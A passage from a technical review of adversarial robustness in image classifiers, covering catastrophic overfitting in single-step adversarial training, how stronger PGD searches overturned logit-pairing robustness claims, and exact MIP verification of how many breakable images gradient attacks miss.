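$$\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

For α = 1.25ε, the setting that Wong and colleagues recommend, the formula gives 0.89ε, or about 7/255 when ε is 8/255. The error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the length, so it is about a fifth smaller than at length ε. For α = 2ε the formula gives the full ε, because every pixel ends at the boundary wherever it started. The random-start network in the table collapsed at this setting.

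If length is what matters, a shorter step without randomness should work as well, and it did. FGSM with a step of 7/255 from the original image reached 45.4%, compared with 45.6% with random starts and 36.4% with a full step. All three figures come from runs that Andriushchenko and Flammarion stopped early to avoid a collapse.

Random starts stop helping when ε is large enough. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked up to ε = 6/255 and training with random starts worked up to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was 0%. On ImageNet at ε = 6/255, accuracy collapsed to 0.1% with random starts but was 20.6% with plain FGSM training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat the ImageNet runs, so this reversal may be due to chance.

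### How many training steps help

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested every network with the same attack, 50 PGD steps and ten restarts on 1,000 images, so the results can be compared across training budgets. The table gives their CIFAR-10 averages over five training runs without early stopping.

| Training search | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 0.0% | 0.0% |
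| One step from a random point | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| One step with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| Two steps | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| Ten steps | 50.0% | 33.2% |

At ε = 8/255, training with a second step closed about two thirds of the gap between one step with a random start and ten steps. The seven-step network from Wong and colleagues scored 50.7% on nearly the same test, so there is no sign of a gain from using ten steps instead of seven. Two steps worked less well on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where they gave 47.3%, compared with 52.1% for ten steps.

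At ε = 16/255, training with two steps was unreliable. The standard deviation across the five runs was 14 points, which means some collapsed and others did not. Collapse is therefore a risk whenever the search has too few steps for its ε, not only when it has one.

A second step can fail to help if the step size is badly chosen. With random starts at ε = 8/255, two steps of ε/2 gave 45.1%, no better than one step, while two steps of ε gave 48.1%. Two steps of ε/2 cannot move every pixel from its random start across its full range.

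Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, extended the comparison to 40 steps. They trained small CIFAR-10 networks with between 10 and 40 steps of ε/6 and attacked each with the same set of searches. The networks were about equally robust. Changing the step size, with the number of steps fixed at 20, made more difference, and steps of ε/2 or ε/4 worked best.

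### How well to solve the inner problem, early and late

The number of steps is a crude measure of how well a search has done, so Wang and colleagues proposed a direct one. For a candidate x′ near the original image x, with gradient g at x′, it is

$$c(x')=\max_{z\in x+S}(z-x')\cdot g=\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1-(x'-x)\cdot g$$

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The measure estimates how much more the loss could rise if the gradient at x′ held everywhere. In the two-pixel example it is 0.6 at the original image and 0 at the worst input, (0.60, 0.50).

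The measure is also 0 at the inferior corner (0.40, 0.30), where one of the example searches got stuck. A low value means that the search has converged, possibly on the wrong peak. The measure is also 0 wherever the gradient is zero, so a network with masked gradients gets a perfect score. It is useful for monitoring a search on a network whose gradients work, but it cannot establish that the gradients work.

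Wang and colleagues found that ten-step searches converged much better at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100. They suspected that strong inputs early in training were causing overfitting, so they replaced the ten-step search (PGD) with a single-step one (FGSM) for the first 20 of 120 epochs. The final network was more robust. They then built a schedule that stops the search on each image once c, which is lower when the search has converged better, falls below a threshold. They lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0 over the first 100 epochs.

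On a small CIFAR-10 network, this schedule raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 40.0% to 42.4%, but under a 30-step search with a different objective it raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. On a large network, the gains over figures published by Mądry's group were 2.9 and 0.5 points. Most of the improvement disappeared when the objective changed, so these results are weak evidence that strong searches do harm early in training.

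The argument that extra steps are unnecessary is stronger for early training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured a gradient alignment of 0.85 in an untrained deep network, so one step should come close to the worst input at that stage. A developer can save computation by using one step early and more steps later, when the loss is less linear.

### Single-step training in 2025 and 2026

Newer one-step methods produce models nearly as robust as those from multi-step training. Pan and Yao reran more than twenty fast training methods with the same network, schedule and data, and tested the resulting models with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, multi-step PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.5% accuracy under attack in 7,027 seconds. LIET, a one-step method that Pan and colleagues published in 2025, reached 50.0% in 2,605 seconds. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET scored 19.9% and the multi-step method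 19.8%.

Other methods were less dependable. NuAT, which penalizes differences between a network's outputs on original and changed images, reached 50.1% on CIFAR-10 but only 14.4% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where LIET reached 26.6%. Random-start FGSM averaged 43.1% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points across three runs. These results also make methods that collapse look better than they are, because Pan and Yao kept the weights from the epoch that did best against ten-step PGD on held-out images. Plain FGSM training scored 37.3% under this rule.

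Recent work also describes what changes inside the network. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features it had used for more than one class. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a planted pattern that triggers a particular output. On this view, the one-step change becomes the trigger, which would fit the high accuracy on FGSM inputs.

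To find out why training does not reverse a collapse, Pan compared the weights during one with their running average, which stayed robust. Moving from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, but removed 69% to 77% of the accuracy under ten-step PGD. The training loss therefore does almost nothing to push the optimizer back toward robust weights, and a developer who watches it gets almost no warning of the collapse.

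### Catching the collapse during training

A short multi-step search detects the collapse during training. Wong and colleagues ran five-step PGD on a single batch of training images at the end of each epoch, and stopped training if accuracy suddenly dropped. With 128 images in a batch, this adds less than 1% to the computation in a one-step epoch. With early stopping, the two settings in their table that had otherwise collapsed scored 38.9% and 40.4% under the full test. Accuracy on unchanged images was lower, about 71% instead of 85% or more, because training ended before the network had finished learning.

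Such a check can miss the collapse if it uses too few steps. In Pan's runs, accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86% during the collapse, while ten-step PGD made the model misclassify nearly every image.

Pan uses the ten-step check to repair the network instead of ending the run. If accuracy on 1,000 held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value, he resets the weights to their running average. In one run, a threshold of 10 points delayed the reset by an epoch, so the final accuracy under AutoAttack was 7.9% instead of 50.6%. None of his four CIFAR-10 runs with the 8-point threshold collapsed, though only one of them triggered the reset. Without the reset, two of four runs collapsed. Pan notes that four successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. The method fails with plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually loses its robustness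 too.

Even a ten-step check can miss a failure. Pan reports one run that kept a high accuracy under the ten-step check while its robustness on test images disappeared. In the benchmark, three CIFAR-10 networks trained with ELLE, a method that encourages local linearity, averaged 47.2% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points. The AutoAttack figures are consistent with two networks near 47% and one near 3%, although Pan and Yao had selected all three for their accuracy under ten-step PGD. A developer who uses a short check to decide when to stop training therefore needs a stronger search to measure the trained network's robustness.

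## Logit pairing: robustness that disappeared with more steps and restarts

A short search is most dangerous as the final test of a defence, because no stronger test follows it. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) reported the best robust accuracy yet on ImageNet, measured with searches of at most ten steps. Later that year, two other groups ran longer searches on models trained with the same methods and found that most of the robustness was gone.

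### Three penalties on the output scores

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Write f(x) for the list of logits for an image x. Adversarial logit pairing starts from adversarial training on an equal mix of ordinary images xᵢ and bad inputs x̃ᵢ found near them. For a batch of m images, it adds to the loss

$$\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert f(x_i)-f(\tilde{x}_i)\rVert_2^2$$

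where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network only that an image and its changed version have the same label. The penalty also teaches it that the changed picture of a cat should resemble that particular cat more than it resembles other cats.

Clean logit pairing applies the same kind of penalty to random pairs of unchanged training images, which usually belong to different classes. Kannan's group included it only to measure how much the pairing itself contributed, and was surprised when it made networks look robust on MNIST and SVHN. The group guessed that the penalty worked by keeping the logits small, which would stop the network from becoming overconfident. This guess led to logit squeezing, which penalizes the size of f(x) directly. Both methods also add random noise to the training images.

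Clean pairing and squeezing need no inner loop, so they take little more compute than ordinary training. Adversarial training on ImageNet took the group about six days on 53 graphics processors. A method that gave similar robustness with less compute would have been valuable, and squeezing seemed to come close on MNIST, with 86.4% robust accuracy compared with 93.2% for adversarial training.

The main claim was that adversarial pairing reached 27.9% robust accuracy on ImageNet with ε = 16/255, compared with 3.9% for the group's adversarial training without pairing and 1.5% for the best earlier method. These figures are for targeted attacks, in which the tester picks a wrong class for each image and the search tries to make the model choose it. Researchers often prefer targeted attacks on ImageNet because an untargeted search can succeed just by making the model confuse two similar dog breeds.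 Targeted attacks are also easier for the model to resist, because the search has to reach one particular class.

Kannan and colleagues took the worst result over several single-step and multi-step attacks. The multi-step attacks used at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each, so they could move a pixel by at most 20/255. The pixel's permitted range is 32/255 wide, so a multi-step attack that starts near one end of the range cannot reach the other.

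### A hundred steps, then a thousand

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested the ImageNet model that Kannan's group had released. Using the group's own test code, they found that raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 sharply lowered accuracy. They then ran their own PGD attack until it converged or reached 1,000 steps. Under this targeted attack, the model classified 0.6% of the images correctly and assigned 98.6% to the attacker's class. Under an untargeted attack, its accuracy was 0.1%.

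Kannan's group acknowledged the result in private correspondence but replied that the figures in its paper came from different models, which it had not released. The 0.6% therefore does not directly refute the 27.9%. The training may have differed too. The released model was trained on ordinary images with the pairing penalty, whereas the paper mainly recommends adding the penalty to adversarial training. But outsiders could not check the 27.9% without the unreleased models, and a ten-step search is weak evidence for it.

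Engstrom and colleagues investigated why the short search had failed by tracking the loss at each step on the released model and on an ordinarily trained one. The search generally needed more steps to succeed on the model trained with logit pairing, but at ε = 16/255 the accuracy of both models fell to roughly 0%. At this ε, pairing delayed misclassification but prevented almost none of it. A test that stops at a fixed step counts an image as correctly classified even if the model would misclassify it after more steps.

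They also plotted the loss around test images along two directions, the sign of the gradient and a random direction. With pairing, the surface was sometimes bumpier, and the loss was lower close to the original image. A search with small steps has to climb out of that dip before it makes progress.

### Ten thousand starts on MNIST

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested all three methods, varying the number of steps, the step size and the number of restarts. They trained the MNIST networks themselves because Kannan's group had not released any for clean pairing or squeezing. The limit ε was 76.5 on the 0-to-255 scale, which equals the 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale that Mądry's group had used. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 test digits. "Half" means training on an equal mix of ordinary images and bad inputs, and "full"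 means training on bad inputs only.

| Training | 40 steps of 2.55, 1 start | 200 steps of 50, 1 start | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary images + adversarial pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Half adversarial | 95.6% | 93.1% | 88.2% |
| Half adversarial + pairing | 97.2% | 95.3% | 89.9% |
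| Full adversarial | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Full adversarial + pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

The two methods that need little compute lost nearly all their apparent robustness. For squeezing, taking more and larger steps lowered measured robust accuracy by 31.6 points, and adding restarts lowered it by another 34.0. A tester who improved only the steps would still have measured 39% robust accuracy. For clean pairing, the drops were 33.3 and 25.0 points.

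The retrained squeezed network may not have been as good as the original, since it scored 70.6% under the default test and Kannan's group had reported 86.4% for its own. But the default test overstated the retrained network's accuracy by more than 65 points, so a score of 86.4% on the same kind of test is not credible evidence of robustness.

Restarts also mattered for networks whose robustness was real. With full adversarial training, accuracy under attack fell from 95.2% to 92.7% with the better steps and to 88.0% with the restarts, so the default search found only 40% of the errors that the strongest search found.

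The strongest search is very expensive. A digit that survives it takes 2 million forward-and-backward passes, 50,000 times as many as the default test.

### Step size and step count

The step size and the number of steps change together in the table, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed. Mosbach and colleagues chose the new values by a grid search, running PGD with many combinations of step size and step count and comparing the resulting accuracies. The default combination worked poorly against the squeezed and clean-paired networks.

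The small steps more likely failed because of the shape of the loss than because they couldn't move pixels far enough. Most MNIST pixels are almost fully black or white and can move in only one direction, by at most 76.5, while 40 steps of 2.55 can cover 102. A step of 50 moves such a pixel across about two thirds of its range at once, so the search can jump over a dip in the loss that would trap a search with small steps.

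Experiments on label smoothing, a close relative of logit squeezing, support this. Label smoothing trains the network towards less confident answers. In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested several settings, the strongest of which gives the correct class a target probability of only 0.19 and each of the nine others 0.09. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, with ε = 8/255, and divided a fixed total search distance of 2ε into more and smaller steps. Accuracy was 64.0% with 10 steps, 74.8% with 20 and 73.2% with 40, so the search was weaker with 20 or 40 small steps than with 10 larger ones. On an adversarially trained network, the same change made the search slightly stronger, lowering accuracy from 52.3% to 51.1%.

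On other networks, taking more steps can make the attack much stronger. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2019) proposed a stronger form of logit squeezing as a replacement for adversarial training. One of the paper's CIFAR-10 networks had 52.3% accuracy under 20 PGD steps, compared with the 45.8% that Mądry's group had published for adversarial training. Nine restarts lowered the accuracy only to 49.9%, but 1,000 steps lowered it to 40.9%. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledged that their network was less robust than the adversarially trained one under such strong attacks.

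A tester therefore cannot know in advance whether a search needs larger steps, more steps or more starts to fool a network. Settings that work well on other models are a poor guide. When Croce and Hein tried six step sizes between ε/75 and ε on a range of models, ε/10 worked best on average for per-pixel limits. The 20-step search used that same step size and left the label-smoothed network at 74.8% accuracy.

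A grid search takes less computation than 10,000 restarts, and a tester can run it on a sample of the images. Picking the combination of settings that gives the lowest accuracy is fair, because every error the search finds is one the model actually makes.

### Inputs that only rare starting points break

For individual digits, Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final losses of 10,000 PGD runs on the clean-paired network. For some digits, only runs from unusually good starting points exceeded 2.30, the loss above which an error is guaranteed, while the rest ended at lower local maxima. By contrast, Mądry's group had found tightly clustered final losses on its own networks.

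The accuracies in the table also imply that some digits were much easier to break than others. One start left 39.0% of the digits unbroken on the squeezed network. If every digit had had the same 61% chance of breaking on each start, five starts would have left fewer than 1% unbroken, but 5.0% were still unbroken after 10,000. By the restart formula from the first section, 10,000 starts have a 95% chance of finding a bad input that only 0.03% of starting points lead to, so any bad inputs left for those digits are probably rarer still. The paper gives no accuracies between one start and 10,000, so it is unclear how many digits a few hundred starts would have broken.

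The label-smoothing experiments isolate the effect of starting points better. A 20-step search from one random start, comparing the correct class's logit with the highest other logit, left the network with 74.1% accuracy. Fu and colleagues then used the same number of steps, step size and kind of objective, but with 20 restarts from points chosen to make the network's outputs as varied as possible. Accuracy fell to 0.15%. Another attack with 18 restarts from random points, each aimed at a different class, left accuracy at 25.0%. The choice of starting points seems to have mattered more than their number, although the two attacks with restarts also differed in their exact objectives.

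Mosbach and colleagues also tried SPSA, which avoids gradients by estimating the slope of the loss from its values at random nearby points. With 200 steps, 8,192 samples per step and a single start, it left the squeezed network with 54.1% accuracy and the clean-paired one with 44.8%. Avoiding gradients isn't enough by itself, because SPSA still climbs the local slope and can get stuck on the same bumps.

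A search that makes larger jumps did much better. *Square Attack* (2019) describes a method that changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack. On the networks that Mosbach's group had released, a single run of up to 20,000 forward passes left 2.6% accuracy for squeezing and 6.1% for clean pairing, compared with 5.0% and 4.1% after PGD with 10,000 restarts. Random search did about as well as PGD with at most a hundredth of the forward passes and no backward passes. The lower figure for squeezing suggests that some digits that survived 10,000 PGD starts could still be attacked successfully, unless the two tests used different samples of digits.

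### Judging robustness from pictures of the loss

Plotting the loss around an image seems to be a low-compute way to check whether a search will have difficulty finding the worst case. Mosbach and colleagues plotted it along two random directions and found many local maxima for networks trained with clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, which is consistent with the number of restarts needed to attack those networks.

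The plots can mislead in both directions. Shafahi and colleagues drew similar ones for the first eight validation images on their squeezed CIFAR-10 network, and took the smooth surfaces as a sign that the network had no hidden bad inputs. Yet a 1,000-step search cut that network's accuracy by more than 11 points. A search can change 3,072 input values, so a plot along two random directions shows almost none of the paths it can take.

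The opposite error is possible on MNIST. For the network trained with adversarial pairing on ordinary images, the plots had a local maximum at the original image, which should hinder a search that starts nearby. Even so, the network kept 88.9% accuracy under 10,000 restarts, as much as the adversarially trained networks.

Measurements taken during a search have similar limits. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* compared adversarially trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing images. Networks with substantially different robust accuracies had similar average loss curves and similar agreement between successive gradients. The step at which each image was first misclassified distinguished the networks better. That measure would need careful interpretation for networks trained with logit pairing, though, because Engstrom's group found that pairing delayed misclassifications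 without preventing them.

### When a stronger search changes the ranking

A weak search can rank methods in the wrong order, although many papers use one on the assumption that it at least gets the ranking right. In the MNIST table, full adversarial training scores 96.6% with pairing and 95.2% without it under the default search. Under the strongest search, it scores 85.7% with pairing and 88.0% without. The stronger search therefore lowers the score by 10.9 points with pairing, compared with 7.2 points without.

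This reversal is suggestive but not conclusive. The final gap is 23 digits out of 1,000, about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. Mosbach's group also reports only one network for each method. When half the training images were ordinary, pairing stayed ahead, 89.9% to 88.2%.

A much larger reversal occurred on Tiny ImageNet. The next table shows some of the group's results on that dataset and CIFAR-10, with ε = 16/255 for both. The Tiny ImageNet attacks targeted a random wrong class, and the CIFAR-10 attacks were untargeted.

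| Dataset and training | 10 steps of 2, 1 start | 400 steps of 4, 1 start | 400 steps of 4, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, half adversarial | 18.6% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-10, half adversarial + pairing | 21.8% | 11.5% | 10.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, logit squeezing | 12.8% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
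| Tiny ImageNet, Kannan's pairing model | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, full adversarial | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, full adversarial + pairing | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

Kannan's own model ranked first among the Tiny ImageNet models under the ten-step search, 6.3 points ahead of full adversarial training, but was 12.7 points behind it under the strongest search. The model had been fine-tuned from a network trained on the full ImageNet, and it classified 72.0% of unchanged images correctly, against 41.2% for full adversarial training. That higher starting accuracy may have raised its score under the short search. On CIFAR-10, squeezing also led half adversarial training under the short search, but trailed by 1.0 point under the longer search with one start and by 5.6 points with 100 starts.

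Restarts lowered accuracy less on these two datasets than on MNIST. For half adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the longer search with larger steps lowered accuracy by 10.6 points, and using 100 restarts lowered it by only another 0.7.

### What survived of the claim

Clean pairing and squeezing gave no meaningful robustness on any of the three datasets. Adversarial pairing did better when combined with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, adding it to half adversarial training raised accuracy under the strongest search by 3.2 points. On Tiny ImageNet, adding it to full adversarial training raised that accuracy by 0.2 points but lowered accuracy on unchanged images by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether such gains were real or came from a loss surface that was still harder to search.

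Retests with better attacks suggest that some of the gain is real. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without pairing at ε = 8/255. On a smaller network, pairing raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 50.3% to 52.4% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 46.3% to 46.1%. On a larger network, it raised accuracy by 4.8 points under PGD and 1.9 points under AutoAttack. AutoAttack removed more than half of the PGD advantage on both networks. Pairing also lowered accuracy on unchanged images, by 4.5 points on the smaller network and 2.7 on the larger.

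The type of search used to generate adversarial inputs during training may have mattered more than the pairing penalty. On ImageNet, Kannan's group trained against targeted searches. Engstrom and colleagues objected that this departs from the robust training objective, which uses the input with the highest loss, and suggested untargeted searches. Mosbach's group tried this on Tiny ImageNet with half adversarial training. Without pairing, the change raised accuracy under the strongest random-target search from 9.4% to 17.9%, and adding pairing raised it to 20.1%. With full adversarial training, however, training against untargeted searches gave lower accuracy than training against targeted ones (12.5% against 16.3%), and the resulting model classified only 19.6% of unchanged images correctly.

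The ImageNet comparison that made pairing look strong also had a weak baseline. Kannan's group got only 3.9% from adversarial training without pairing. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) followed the same test protocol at the same ε and reported 39.2% for an adversarially trained network without pairing, against a 2,000-step PGD attack. That network was larger, but the difference suggests that the 3.9% came mainly from how the group trained its baseline.

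## Small networks solved exactly: how much gradient search misses

Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the digits that survived 10,000 restarts were robust or just very hard to break. On a small network, an exact verifier can either find a permitted change to each image that causes an error or prove that none exists. A tester can then count the breakable images that gradient search missed. Exhaustive search over bids allows a similar count for small auctions.

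### A network as linear constraints

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote the network as a set of linear constraints with some variables restricted to 0 or 1. Standard solvers can search such a problem exhaustively. Most of a classifier is already linear. The main exceptions are the ReLU units, which output y = max(x, 0) for an input x.

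Suppose that no permitted change to the image can push x below l or above u. If l is at least 0, the unit always outputs x, and if u is at most 0, it always outputs 0. In both cases the unit is linear. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is undecided, and Tjeng and colleagues add a yes-or-no variable a, which is 1 when the unit is on:

$$y \ge x,\quad y \ge 0,\quad y \le x - l(1-a),\quad y \le ua,\quad a\in\{0,1\}$$

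When l = −9 and u = 1, setting a = 0 forces y = 0 and x ≤ 0, and setting a = 1 forces y = x and x ≥ 0. The constraints therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly.

A toy classifier with one input shows how a solver uses them. Let δ be the change to the input, between −1 and 1, and let the classifier's margin (the correct class's score minus the other class's) be

$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}(\delta+2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(\delta-3) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(5\delta-4)$$

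The classifier is wrong when the margin m is negative. The first unit is always on because its input stays between 1 and 3, and the second is always off because its input stays between −4 and −2. Only the last unit is undecided, with l = −9 and u = 1, which leaves two linear problems. With a = 0, δ is at most 0.8 and the margin is δ + 2, which is lowest at δ = −1, where it equals 1. With a = 1, δ is at least 0.8 and the margin is 18 − 19δ, which falls to −1 at δ = 1. The solver compares the two minima and reports an error at δ = 1.

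PGD with small steps from the original input moves the other way, because lowering δ reduces the margin there. It ends at δ = −1, where the classifier is still correct. Only starting points above δ = 0.8, a tenth of the range, lead to the error.

### Why undecided units set the cost

With k undecided units there are 2^k on-off combinations, about 10^30 for 100 units. A solver rarely has to try them all. It first lets every a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an easier problem and a lower bound on the margin. If that bound rules out an error, the solver is done with the image. Otherwise it splits the problem into two cases, with one a fixed at 0 or 1, and computes a bound for each. On one of the MNIST networks that Tjeng's group tested, more than 95% of the images needed no splitting.

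Training method affects the number of undecided units more than size does. Two of the group's networks had the same design, with 4,804 ReLUs, but one was trained with PGD and the other with certified training, which minimizes a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of the loss on inputs that a search finds. At ε = 0.1, the PGD-trained network had 546 undecided units for an average image and took 136 seconds per image, while the one with certified training had 121 and took 3.5 seconds. A network ten times as large, also with certified training, had 312 and took 46 seconds.

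Solve time also depends on how many wrong digits the initial bounds rule out. A network with just 500 ReLUs, 298 of them undecided, took 312 seconds per image. Its initial bounds never ruled out any of the nine wrong digits, so the solver had to consider all of them.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set called Relusplitter, which gives better evidence that undecided units cause the difficulty. Relusplitter's designers rewrite a network so that it computes the same function but has more undecided units, and the rewritten network is harder to verify.

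Loose bounds l and u have the same effect, because they leave more units undecided. When Tjeng and colleagues computed bounds that held for every possible image, rather than just for the permitted changes to one image, the average time on the certified network rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds, excluding about an hour of one-off preparation.

### PGD marked against the exact answer

On that certified network, the verifier found errors for 4.38% of the 10,000 MNIST test images at ε = 0.1 and proved the rest robust. This gave the first exact worst-case error for an MNIST classifier at that ε. PGD had found errors for 4.11%.

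Each row of the table is one of the five networks for which the verifier settled every image. The last column gives the share of breakable images that PGD missed. An image is breakable if the network gets it right unchanged but wrong under some permitted change.

| Network | ε | Error, unchanged images | Error under PGD | Exact worst-case error | Breakable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
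| Convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Fully connected, PGD-trained | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Convolutional, certified | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Convolutional, certified | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The first gap is 27 images at ε = 0.1 and 976 at ε = 0.4. The verifier also found an error on every image where PGD found one.

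Tjeng and colleagues describe PGD as starting from one random point. They give step counts for the PGD runs used in training (8 or 200) but not for the ones in this comparison. Some of the gap may therefore come from using too few steps, and restarts would probably have narrowed it.

The share missed does not always grow with ε. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) compared PGD with the same exact verifier on four small, fully connected MNIST networks with certified training. Its figures imply that PGD missed 10% of the breakable images at ε = 0.1, 12% at 0.2 and 0.3, and 9% at 0.4. These networks were much less accurate, with 68% error on unchanged digits at the largest ε, but the results suggest that the 43% is specific to one network and one search.

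### Bad inputs near the edge of the permitted set

Tjeng and colleagues also examined which images PGD misses on the four convolutional networks in the table. They sorted the breakable images into bins 0.01 wide by the size of the smallest change that causes an error, then counted how many in each bin a single PGD run had broken.

PGD broke most images for which a small change was enough, but its success rate fell sharply as the smallest successful change approached ε. This is likely because when errors begin close to the original image, they and the starting points that lead PGD to them usually fill more of the permitted set.

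The toy classifier's smallest successful change is 18/19, or about 0.95. The search finds an error from 10% of starting points when ε = 1, and from 23% when ε = 1.5. A network's measured robustness is therefore least reliable when the smallest successful change for many of its images is just below ε.

PGD also succeeded less often on networks trained for a larger ε, even when the smallest change was the same and well below either network's ε. This fits the rising share of misses in the table.

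Tjeng and colleagues warned that if training maximized the number of bad inputs at a distance just below ε, the network would look robust to PGD while remaining vulnerable. They did not train such a network. Adversarial training with a weak inner loop could have a similar effect by accident, though they did not test this either. SoundnessBench, another test set in the 2026 competition, deliberately includes errors that PGD is meant to miss, to catch verifiers that report a proof where an error exists.

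### The eight that became a two

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example with a larger and fully stated search budget. They trained an MNIST network by a certified method that passes a range of possible values through each layer. They then ran PGD on a test image of a handwritten eight, with ε = 0.1 and 200 steps from each of ten random starts. The network still classified the worst image they found as an eight, but an exact solver found a permitted image that the network classified as a two.

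To see why PGD had failed, they plotted the loss on a plane through the original image, with one axis towards PGD's result and the other towards the solver's. The errors lay only in a corner of the permitted set. Over much of the plane, the gradient pointed towards PGD's result instead, so a search that followed it ended at the wrong local maximum, as the toy search does from any start below 0.8.

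Gowal and colleagues also blame the step size. They argue that unless the steps shrink enough, the projection makes the search bounce between the edges of the permitted set without reaching the corner. But if the slope for every pixel kept its sign, PGD's usual update would push each pixel to the end of its range and reach a corner even if the steps didn't shrink. The search bounces only when slopes change sign along the way, so the misleading gradients were probably the more important cause.

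Ten failed starts are also weaker evidence than they seem. By the restart formula, as many as 26% of starting points could still lead to an error, at the 95% confidence level. A few dozen more starts might have found the two.

Over the full test set, the same budget left sizeable gaps between the error PGD found and the solver's upper bound on worst-case error. For a network with 1.66% error on unchanged digits, PGD found 3.90% error at ε = 0.2, and the solver's upper bound was 4.48%. The figures were 6.12% and 8.05% at ε = 0.3, and 10.34% and 14.88% at ε = 0.4. Excluding digits the network already misclassified, PGD therefore missed at most 21%, 30% and 34% of the breakable images. The true shares may be lower because Gowal and colleagues counted an image as breakable whenever the solver ran out of time.

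### How far attack and proof agree on larger networks

On larger networks exact solvers often run out of time, so researchers also use approximate proofs. The simplest kind solves only the easier problem, in which each a may be any value between 0 and 1. Such a proof is valid when it succeeds, but it can fail on robust images. For example, 2·ReLU(δ) − ReLU(2δ) is always 0, but if δ ranges from −1 to 1, the loosened constraints allow the expression to be 1 at δ = 0. This slack accumulates from layer to layer.

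In 2019, Salman and colleagues used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds that any method of this kind could give. For ten MNIST images, they compared the largest ε at which they could prove a network robust with the smallest ε at which PGD found an adversarial example. PGD's ε was 1.5 to 5 times the certified ε on ordinary and PGD-trained networks, and less than 1.5 times on networks with certified training. On all the CIFAR-10 networks, it was 1.5 to 2 times the certified ε.

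The gap between the attack's result and the proof's does not show which is closer to the exact error. On the certified MNIST networks that the exact verifier solved, PGD was closer at ε = 0.1, where the exact error was 14.45%, PGD found 13.39% and the approximate proof gave 17.24%. The proof was closer at ε = 0.3, where the exact error was 59.85%, PGD found 57.29% and the proof gave 60.17%.

Current verifiers combine approximate bounds with splitting. The strongest, α,β-CROWN, computes the bounds quickly on graphics processors. When a bound is too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem, for example by fixing an undecided unit as on or off, and tightens the bounds for each part. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN won that year's competition. It won again in 2026, solving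 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%) by finding 1,182 errors and proving 1,982 properties.

The designers select the problems, so these totals do not show how much PGD misses in ordinary use. For the vision-transformer set, they removed images that PGD could break with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and images that a simple proof could settle. SuperSimple, an entry that looks for errors only with PGD, found 1,007 errors. But its results cover 17 sets of problems and the winner's cover 24, so relying on PGD does not explain the whole difference.

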